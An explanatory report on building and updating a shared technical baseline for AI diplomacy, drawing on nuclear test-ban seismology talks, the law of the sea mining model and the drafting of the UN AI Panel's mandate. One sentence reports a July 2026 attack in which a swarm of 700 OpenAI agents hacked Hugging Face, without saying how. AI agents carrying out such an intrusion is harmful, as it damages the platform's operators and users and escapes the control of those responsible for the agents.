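# Keeping the technical baseline current in international AI negotiations

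## AI negotiations and the technical baseline they need

Governments now discuss artificial intelligence (AI) at the United Nations, in talks between the United States and China, and at summits where heads of government meet the companies that build AI systems. Most diplomats are new to the topic. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Possible subjects of agreement include limits on the most capable systems, tests before release, warnings after serious incidents, and human control over weapons. Parties cannot bargain over these if they disagree about what the systems do. A *technical baseline* is the account of the facts that the parties agree to use as the starting point for negotiation.

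The lack of common definitions is already a practical problem. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that negotiators in the next round should first settle which situations count as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control, because later coordination is impossible without a common definition.

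Even a settled answer would go out of date during the talks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in August 2025, presented its first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the report as finding that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks is doubling roughly every four to seven months. The next UN meeting on AI governance comes ten months after the one that received the report. A delegation that arrived with only the July figures would be badly out of date, because capacity would have grown by a factor of 2^(10/7), or about 2.7, at the slower rate and 2^(10/4), or about 5.7, at the faster rate.

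Single events can matter as much as the trend. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in May 2026, and their officials held the first one in September. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source AI platform Hugging Face, so a briefing on AI and cybersecurity from May could not have covered the attack. Lim and Kok (2026) call the incident unprecedented in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

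### What belongs in a baseline

The UN Panel's finding on software tasks can illustrate how a technical baseline differs from forecasts, value judgements and policy proposals. The claim that capacity doubled every four to seven months over a stated period is factual, and other researchers can check it by running the tests again. The claim that the doubling will continue until 2028 is a forecast. The claim that a system able to work alone for a month is too dangerous to release is a value judgement, because it depends on how much risk people will accept and for what benefit. "States should license such systems" is a policy proposal.

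To be useful in a negotiation, a factual claim must also include the system tested, the date, the tools it had, the test used, the success rate, and who ran the test. A good baseline lists what nobody has measured, too. The parties do not have to believe every line. A government may privately think a figure is too high and still accept it as the shared working number, much as two sides in a commercial dispute may accept one surveyor's valuation.

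The four are kept apart because different people have the authority to settle them. Experts can settle a measurement, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk a country should bear. If a panel mixes measurements with policy judgments, any government that dislikes the policy has a motive to attack the measurements. The UN Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations for roughly this reason. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence.

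It is hard to keep the technical baseline separate from judgements about what matters, because choosing what to measure already involves such a judgement. A panel makes one, for example, when it tests whether AI systems can help with cyberattacks before it tests how well they perform in Swahili. Forecasts are harder to handle. Diplomats who write rules in 2027 are writing them for the systems of 2028 and later, so an account limited to established facts will describe the wrong systems. The UN Panel's own report notes that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. It is probably best to put forecasts next to the baseline, label them as forecasts, and let the parties dispute them separately.

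The word "baseline" has two meanings in this field. The European Union meant an account of the facts when it called in July 2026 for a credible, independent scientific baseline. UN Secretary-General António Guterres may well have meant minimum requirements for developers when he called in November for "common baselines for frontier AI systems" (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Such requirements are policy, and they presuppose a factual baseline.

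### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Researchers usually judge expert advice to governments by three qualities, which David Cash, William Clark and colleagues set out in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Credibility* is the scientific adequacy of the evidence and arguments. *Relevance*, which they called salience, is how well the advice fits what decision-makers need to know at the time. *Legitimacy* is the perception that the process was fair, unbiased and respectful of the differing values and interests of the people it affects.

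All three qualities depend on who is judging. An assessment that American officials find rigorous may look to officials elsewhere like the work of the industry it describes. Cash and colleagues also found that improving one quality usually weakens the others. This tension is sharp in frontier AI. A developer's own tests of an unreleased model are about as relevant as evidence can be, but outsiders have little means of checking them and rival governments have little reason to trust them. A panel with members from every region gains legitimacy, but appointments and drafting take months, and the systems change in the meantime.

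Legitimacy matters especially at the UN because so many governments are new to AI discussions. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July 2026 meeting had never taken part in one, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The UN Panel has members from all five UN regions, and a brief it released on 22 November discussed the value of testing AI systems in countries' own languages, which is important to many of the newcomers. A panel that looked only at dangerous capabilities might serve the United States and China better but lose the support of many other governments.

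### The forums and their status

As of December 2026, the main forums hold dialogues or produce texts that governments and companies sign voluntarily. None of them is negotiating a treaty that would limit AI systems.

The widest forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all 193 member states. The General Assembly created it and the UN Panel by the same resolution, and the panel's yearly report informs its sessions. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that the submissions were split over purpose, with governments ranking help with building capacity first and most other groups ranking safety first. The second session will be in New York in May 2027, alongside a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement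 on digital technology. The resolution also provides for consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" on the priorities for AI governance, which will feed into that review. These understandings are the closest thing to negotiated text on the UN calendar, but they will not be binding. The Dialogue's current mandate covers only the New York session, whereas the panel has a three-year remit, so the panel could outlast the Dialogue.

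The talks between the United States and China involve far fewer people and may matter more, since the two countries make the most powerful models. Trump and Xi discussed the idea in Beijing in May 2026, but Lim and Kok report that they did not formalise it then, although some accounts date the agreement to that month. Economic officials have led the work so far. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and said afterwards that the dialogue now existed. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the September talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries and placed them under the existing mechanism for trade consultations.

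The leaders confirmed the arrangement at a summit in Washington later that week, but the two official versions differ slightly. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange "by" November. The Chinese State Council's version, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, has an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in" November. The White House had said that both sides agreed to use the new name. The difference is harmless in itself, but since the two governments used different names for AI in a joint announcement, they will probably need time to agree on a phrase like "loss of control".

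It is unclear whether the November round of the US–China AI dialogue took place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. That exchange would have been a first step towards a shared baseline. The leaders met on 19 November, and the AI result that Bessent announced the next day was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human. The Reuters report on this, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no session of the AI dialogue and no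 exchange on testing. Five days after the meeting, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the next session as set for November. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

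Mistrust limits what the two countries can communicate through this channel. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Beijing called the charge groundless. Lim and Kok also recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their counterparts. In the same article, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful, arguing that an alert system needs only an admission that both sides are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Sun adds that agreed categories of incident would help to establish the facts early in a crisis. Those categories would themselves be a small technical baseline.

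Governments and companies have also signed voluntary texts. One is the Paris Call for AI Security. By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to a count by French President Emmanuel Macron reported by allAfrica. Macron proposed that only companies that accept the text's principles be allowed to sell in the signatories' markets.

Macron made both points in a video message to the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, which Barbados and the UN co-hosted. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended. The resulting Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity mainly calls for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

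At the close of the summit, Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, and urged them to develop it within a year. He also wanted countries to be able to compare evaluations and use the same terms, as 谭 (2026) reports in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. The next day, 24 November, he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. In the same speech, covered in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said that the UN Panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from.

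No government has to act on these appeals. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the one-year target. The two leading AI powers also disagree on whether this work belongs at the UN. China's foreign ministry says the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Meanwhile, China is building its own forum. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its tentative seat. The agreement sets up the institution but leaves rules on what AI systems may do for later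 talks.

### The panels that supply baselines

Two expert bodies already assess AI for governments: the UN Panel and the group that produces the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report). The Safety Report began after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Bengio also chairs it.

Older fields offer longer records of *assessment panels*, standing groups of experts whom governments appoint to tell them what the evidence shows:

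- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, reviews climate research in reports whose summaries governments approve line by line.
- The Montreal Protocol panels advise the parties to the 1987 ozone treaty on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals that the treaty controls.
- The Group of Scientific Experts worked in Geneva from 1976 on how to detect underground nuclear tests, two decades before governments concluded a comprehensive test ban.
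- The Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) advises on scientific advances that bear on the treaty banning those weapons.

Governments have also had a technical baseline without a standing panel. In the late 1970s, delegates negotiating the law of the sea used a computer model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate the costs and earnings of deep seabed mining.

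## How expert baselines shaped the nuclear test ban and the law of the sea

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to settle the facts about detecting nuclear tests before they negotiated a ban on testing. Their experts agreed on a report in eight weeks, but within five months the two governments were disputing whether it was still accurate. A second group of experts worked on the same subject from 1976 to 1996, and its design became the core of a monitoring system that still operates. Much of the difference in outcome comes from how each group dealt with new data.

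### The Conference of Experts

The United States and the Soviet Union had argued for a decade about whether a test ban or a working control system should come first. The United States wanted the control system first because it feared secret Soviet tests, while the Soviet Union suspected that inspections without a treaty would serve American spies. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed technical talks, calling such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early talks, reports that the Soviets took this to mean the talks were a formality before a treaty, while the Americans took it to mean the talks would test whether a treaty was feasible.

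The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. One Western team of Americans, Britons, French and Canadians faced separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania, although Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* calls it in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the three American delegates were an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter and a "neutral" chairman, the physicist James Fisk. The State Department sent only three junior observers. The Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, who later headed the Soviet side in the treaty talks.

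The experts had little trouble with explosions in the air and at sea. Underground explosions were much harder to identify because their seismic waves look like those of an earthquake. A network must first detect the waves and then identify their source. The experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear test, the American Rainier shot of September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT).

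Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that a network able to identify 90% of events down to one kiloton would need about 650 posts, which Fedorov called unacceptable. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then offered a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of earthquakes at least as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining earthquakes, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. Both sides agreed to recommend a system similar to Penney's.

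The 5-kiloton figure was only partly a scientific finding, since choosing among networks of 110, 170 or 650 posts also meant choosing how much cheating to risk. Richards and Zavales see the same problem in test-ban debates ever since, with the question of what can be detected turning into the question of whether that is good enough. The experts also left open who would order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event to trigger one, while the Soviets wanted a commission, in which each member had a veto, to decide case by case.

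For a few months the baseline worked as Eisenhower had hoped. The day after the conference closed, he proposed formal treaty talks and offered to stop testing for a year once they began. The talks opened on 31 October. The first Soviet draft treaty relied on the experts' network for verification, so the diplomats did not have to begin by arguing about seismology.

### New data from Nevada

That October, before the pause in testing, the United States carried out a series of tests called Hardtack II. On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate told Tsarapkin that the results made detection look much harder. An explosion of a given yield appeared to produce weaker seismic waves than the experts had assumed. Since weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, inspectors would have to distinguish the explosion from many more earthquakes. The Americans now thought the Geneva network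 would identify 90% of events only above about 20 kilotons.

The new evidence was thin. Richards and Zavales count eight underground explosions in the series and say only two provided data good enough to judge the network. Barth counts seven, five of which produced significant seismic waves.

For months the Soviets refused to consider the data, arguing that the American seismometers were not those specified in the 1958 report. Fisk later replied that no existing instrument, including the Soviets' own, met the specification. The Americans had meanwhile introduced a theory called decoupling. According to this theory, a bomb set off in a large enough cavity would produce a seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade one.

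The Soviets gave in to diplomatic pressure and sent scientists to a new meeting, Technical Working Group 2, in November and December 1959. The US government told its scientists to update the estimates of what the network could detect, but the Soviet agenda ruled out renegotiating them. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as a binding legal document and the American analysis of the new data as mere "views".

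The scientific quarrel came down to a formula for converting an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, into a seismic magnitude *M*. The Americans used every data point and got

*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*.

The Soviets left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes without the stations they thought unreliable, and got

*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

At 20 kilotons the two formulas nearly agree, giving magnitudes of 4.95 and 5.07. At one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2, and far more earthquakes exceed the lower magnitude than the higher one. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. Competent American and Soviet scientists, working from the same few explosions, now reached estimates that differed by a factor of eight: 25,000 for the Americans and 3,000 for the Soviets.

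The group could not agree on joint conclusions. It issued an account of its proceedings, with one annex listing agreed technical improvements and three others giving the Soviet, British and American views. In Barth's reading of the transcripts, every scientist's position matched his nationality.

The diplomats negotiated for three more years. In February 1960 the United States proposed a partial ban that would permit underground tests below magnitude 4.75. The Soviets accepted that threshold in March, on condition that both sides also temporarily refrain from smaller tests. The two sides then disagreed over the number of inspections on Soviet soil. In 1961 the Americans wanted 20 a year and the Soviets offered three. By early 1963 President Kennedy had lowered the American demand to between eight and ten, but Khrushchev would not go above three. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the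 atmosphere, in space and under water, and contained no verification system. It did not cover underground tests, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

### Technical and political causes

The American estimates of 1959 were badly wrong. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that year that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists put the figure at about zero. They had learned to compare the waves that travel through the Earth's interior with those that travel along its surface, which are much weaker after an explosion than after an earthquake of similar size. Researchers published this work from 1963 onwards, too late for the talks. Richards and Zavales estimate that the Geneva network, which was never built, would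 have performed about ten times better than the United States demanded in 1963. The Soviet experts' optimism was closer to the truth, although they could not prove it at the time.

The data were sparse enough for honest scientists to interpret them in line with their existing views, so it would be too simple to accuse them of arguing on government orders. The American case for decoupling came jointly from Albert Latter, who openly opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter. Barth found nothing in the official records to show that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told its team to stress disagreement.

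Politics explains more of what happened later. By August 1962, American research had cut the expected number of unidentified seismic events of magnitude 4.75 and above in the Soviet Union to between 10 and 15 a year. The two sides' positions had moved only a little despite this better baseline. The Soviets still rejected inspections as espionage, and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a full ban even if the two sides agreed on a number of inspections. Richards and Zavales give the technical side more weight. They think the general belief that seismology was inadequate did much to prevent a comprehensive treaty. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the pessimistic figures of 1959 continued to circulate in Congress after newer research had revised them.

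The magnitude threshold could also have set unequal limits without either side knowing it when they signed. In 1960 American experts thought magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 20 kilotons. Seismologists later found that it corresponded to about 10 kilotons at the Nevada test site and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where the rock carries seismic waves more efficiently. A treaty with that threshold would have limited the Soviet Union to explosions a quarter the size of those allowed in Nevada.

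An early hint came in March 1960, when the Soviets set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported seismic waves as strong as those of a 5-kiloton explosion under Nevada conditions. Latter would not accept this without confirming details. Richards and Zavales think the report was about right. That spring Washington and Moscow agreed in principle on joint seismic research, but they could not agree on safeguards to stop the research explosions from serving weapons work. Washington postponed its nuclear research explosions indefinitely.

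### Twenty years of joint trials

After a session of experts in Geneva in July 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that such occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the Group of Scientific Experts to their idea of a continuous process with a political mandate. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group on 22 July 1976 and asked it to specify a worldwide monitoring system of seismic stations, communication links and data centres.

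The Group was easy to join because its mandate was narrow. Governments confined it to seismology for political reasons, and Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, adds that taking part did not commit any government to open treaty negotiations. Experts from 21 member states, including both superpowers, India, Egypt and Nigeria, attended the early sessions, and six other countries came by invitation. When the conference began negotiating a treaty in January 1994, the Group had been meeting for about four weeks a year for more than 17 years, and hundreds of people in the participating countries were building stations and analysing data for it. The Group had only two chairmen in its lifetime, the second of whom was Dahlman, although the chair normally rotates in that system.

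The Group had settled the main features of its design by 1978 and then tested them in three worldwide trials.

| Trial | Stations | Data centres | What participants exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 75, in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington area | Basic readings, sent over the world weather service's network |
| April to June 1991 | 60, in 34 countries | The same three and Canberra | Readings, plus segments of the full recordings over fast links |
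| January 1995 to early 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary, with 60 countries taking part by the end | Washington area only | Continuous data from primary stations, and data on request from the others |

Each trial changed the design. The first showed that equipment and standards needed more work. The Group concluded from the second that one data centre would serve better than four, and it tested that arrangement in the third. The technology changed even more. Console recalls that in the 1970s stations sent their bulletins by telex at 80 bits per second. The 1991 trial moved 3.1 megabytes a day, and the present system moves 36 gigabytes.

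Politics constrained the Group even though its scientists worked well together. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes how the Soviet Union and its allies insisted on small steps until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador suddenly proposed exchanging full seismic recordings. The Group published a revised design in 1989, eleven years after the first.

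A separate experiment between the superpowers settled the question that Latter had dismissed in 1960. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and many Americans suspected the Soviets of breaking it because some Soviet tests produced such strong seismic waves. In 1988 each country set off an explosion at its own test site and let the other measure it there with its own instruments. The two explosions had similar yields, but a seismic station in Norway recorded magnitude 6.9 for the Soviet one and 5.1 for the American one. NORSAR's scientists had already found that another type of wave gave a more reliable estimate of yield, and by that measure the Soviet test was within the limit. Ringdal and colleagues write that no sign of controversy over yields remained afterwards. The geology was the same as in 1960, but each side could now take its own measurements at the other's explosion.

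When treaty talks opened in 1994, the negotiators took over much of the Group's work. The list of 50 primary seismic stations in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 came largely from the third trial. The Group also proposed the auxiliary network, which the negotiators changed slightly before settling on 120 stations. The treaty's data centre in Vienna started out with the trial centre's software. The treaty also includes stations that detect sound waves in the air and oceans, and others that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Their networks follow the seismic one. The experts had much less shared experience of these methods, so they first had to establish what each could do. Satellite observation had never had a broad international trial either, and the negotiators left it out, partly because of its price.

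The praise for the Group's methods comes from insiders. Dahlman chaired the Group, Ringdal was its scientific secretary for all 20 years and Console was a member. The Group was also lucky that the Cold War had ended and that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had stopped testing before the treaty talks began. The treaty is still not in force despite the Group's technical success. Eight of the 44 ratifications it requires were missing in 2021, and NORSAR notes that Russia withdrew its own in 2023. The monitoring system works nonetheless, and it detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Brazil and Norway have drawn on the Group's example in proposing a UN body on the verification of nuclear disarmament, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*.

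### The seabed mining model

Negotiators at the law of the sea talks needed a financial baseline for seabed mining. In the 1970s, companies hoped to collect lumps of metal ore, called nodules, from the deep ocean floor. Governments planned an International Seabed Authority that would license the mines and charge for them on behalf of all countries. But nobody knew how much a company could afford to pay, because no such mine had operated before.

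*Getting to Yes* (1981), a negotiation handbook by Roger Fisher and William Ury, gives the best-known version of what followed. India, speaking for developing countries, proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, while the United States wanted no initial fee. Delegates then learned of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) model, which could show how any proposed fee would affect a company's returns.

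The model used discounted cash flow, a standard method that treats a payment as more costly the earlier it is due. India's fee would have been due about five years before a mine earned any revenue. For a company that needs a return of 15% a year, paying $60 million five years early is equivalent to paying 60 × 1.15⁵, or about $121 million, when revenue starts. According to Fisher and Ury, the Indian delegate agreed to reconsider after seeing results of this kind. The Americans, who had relied mostly on figures from the mining companies, learned that a mine could afford some initial fee, and they also changed their position.

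Developing countries trusted a model built at MIT with American public money, even though American companies wanted to do the mining. This was probably partly because the results embarrassed both sides. MIT had also begun the work before the delegates took it up, so it did not look like an argument for either side. And delegates could test their own proposals on the model instead of taking a report on faith. In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) compares four negotiations in which models played a part and finds that models can do a mediator's work when they appear independent and credible. A negotiator can accept a model's results without conceding anything to the other side.

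The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea put most of the payments late in a mine's life. It set an application fee of $500,000 and a fixed fee of $1 million a year. Once production began, a company could choose between a charge of 5% of the value of its metals, rising to 12%, and a lower charge combined with a share of its profits. The profit share grew with the mine's returns, from 35% to as much as 70%. These terms fit the model's results on early fees. It is harder to say how much of the change the model caused, because the main accounts come from teachers of negotiation, and Sebenius had served on the American delegation.

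The larger bargain failed despite the model. The Reagan administration refused to sign the convention, mainly because of disputes over who would control the seabed and whether companies would have to hand over their technology. In 1994 governments set aside the detailed payment terms. Sebenius had warned that a model may be irrelevant when the parties' basic values clash.

The Authority has since used the method again. MIT Materials Systems Laboratory's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022) examines payment systems for future mining contracts. Competing models now exist, and a comparison published by the International Seabed Authority (2022) examined four of them. The analysts collected data on each model, built simplified copies that reproduced the published results, and used them to identify which assumptions drove the differences. They concluded that the four were "quite similar".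 A similar comparison could have helped Technical Working Group 2 in 1959, before its members began to question each other's motives.

### Agreeing in advance how to reopen a baseline

The 1958 report was a one-time finding by a group that then disbanded. When new data came in, there was no body that both sides trusted to examine them. Neither Barth nor Richards and Zavales mention any agreed procedure for revising the report. The Americans therefore announced a revision on their own, and the Soviets relied on the report's original wording.

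A *reopening rule* would have helped. Under such a rule, parties adopting a baseline also agree on what new evidence would oblige them to review it, who would examine that evidence, and what would stay in force in the meantime. For the Geneva experts, the rule might have been that records from any calibrated seismometer count as evidence, that both sides receive the raw records within a month, and that a joint team reports on them by a fixed date. The later cases had similar arrangements. Each of the Group's trials was in effect a planned reopening. When metal prices changed, the mining model could be rerun with the new prices, and nobody had to disown an earlier conclusion. The text of the Montreal Protocol on ozone includes a reopening rule that requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years.

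Negotiators can most easily agree on a rule for evidence before they know whom the next finding will favour. By January 1959 everyone could see that the Hardtack data helped the opponents of a ban, so even a dispute about seismometers was a dispute about the treaty. AI negotiators would face the same problem if they waited for the next striking test result or incident. In the week after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, any proposal about what evidence counts would have looked like an attempt to blame or excuse an American company. A rule agreed beforehand could specify what triggers an update to the baseline, such as a serious incident or a set score on an agreed test, and could call for national institutes to test the models jointly.

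A government that wants to stall can exploit a rule for reopening agreed figures by repeatedly producing new data. Khrushchev suspected from the start that the technical talks were meant to delay a ban. The rule therefore needs to keep the old figure unless the change exceeds a set minimum, and existing commitments should continue during a review. The rule also cannot create political will. Even with a perfect one, the negotiators of 1963 would have had better numbers on earthquakes but would probably still have disagreed about inspectors on Soviet soil.

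## What a panel is asked to do and what it may not say

Governments set out a panel's task in its *mandate*. Before any expert starts work, they have therefore chosen which questions the technical baseline will answer. For example, governments confined the Group of Scientific Experts to seismology, so the test-ban negotiators of 1994 had much less shared knowledge of other ways to detect explosions.

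The UN Panel's mandate comes from General Assembly resolution 79/325, which governments adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution limits the Panel to existing research and civilian AI, and bars it from prescribing policy.

### The terms of the resolution

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) creates a panel of 40 members. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees may not serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

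The panel's task is to issue scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It does this in one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and in thematic briefs, which are short papers on single issues. The resolution speaks of an annual report "including thematic briefs", which could mean that the briefs are chapters of that report. In its first report, however, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) treats briefs as separate publications that it can issue during the year. That reading is more useful because the field moves so fast.

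The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue. Neither governments nor UN officials approve the findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel.

The resolution provides no new money. The Secretary-General has to find support staff "within existing resources", and states, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which must be public. In June 2026 Bengio told the Assembly how much the members had gained from a retreat in Madrid that April, and asked governments to keep funding such meetings.

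The Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its 82nd session. The members' terms run until February 2029, so governments could change or end the Panel's mandate before then.

### How governments drafted it

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which began in January 2025. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which they issued in February, proposed four tasks that the final mandate does not mention: regular assessments of AI capabilities, "horizon scanning", early warnings about fast-moving technologies, and targeted research on gaps in countries' capacity.

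The first full draft, in March, still listed capabilities and asked the Panel to undertake analysis and identify "model biases". In ICC (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, commented on that draft and asked for a clear statement that the Panel would conduct no new research. It wanted the Panel to collect findings from bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and national AI safety institutes, and warned against duplicating their work. The next draft, in May, no longer listed capabilities and limited the Panel to "existing research". That limit matched the ICC's request, although governments may have had their own reasons to agree to it.

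Dropping the word "capabilities" has made little difference so far. The Panel's July report covers AI capabilities at length, since nobody can assess the risks of AI without saying what it can do. The UN's FAQ still calls the Panel an "early-warning system".

Governments fought harder over their own role. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel on administration and governance, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides had reasonable fears, since governments may ignore findings they had no part in shaping, but the findings will lose credibility if governments guide the experts too closely.

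The May draft came closest to what the developing countries wanted. It would have created a "Plenary on AI", a body under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year, give the Panel input and elect half of the committee that chose the Panel's members, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the draft of 4 June, less than three weeks later, removed the plenary, had the Secretary-General propose a closed list of members, and added the word "non-prescriptive".

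Developing countries did get a provision on government nominees in return. A July draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, did not mention candidates nominated by governments, but the final text gives them "due consideration". When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq, speaking for China and the Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility". Denmark, speaking for the European Union (EU), said the EU had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records both statements.

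Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had suggested a compromise in which a council of 40 member states would approve the experts and the final report by a two-thirds majority. They also wanted the resolution to specify four working groups in advance. One, on AI capabilities and risks, would have been asked to produce an agreed definition of risk and possible thresholds for measuring it. That would have been very useful to negotiators, who still lack common definitions.

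The resolution does not say how the Panel should work, or who should decide. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that sets the rules. The UN Panel's members had to devise their own rules, including those for handling disagreement. According to Oweke, governments had also been unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, so the resolution refers to the whole UN system instead. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from two other UN agencies.

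Governments also weakened the political step that follows the Panel's reports. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, this step was a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance in the June draft and a negotiated declaration in the July draft, but the final text provides only for consultations on "common understandings".

### The vote on the members

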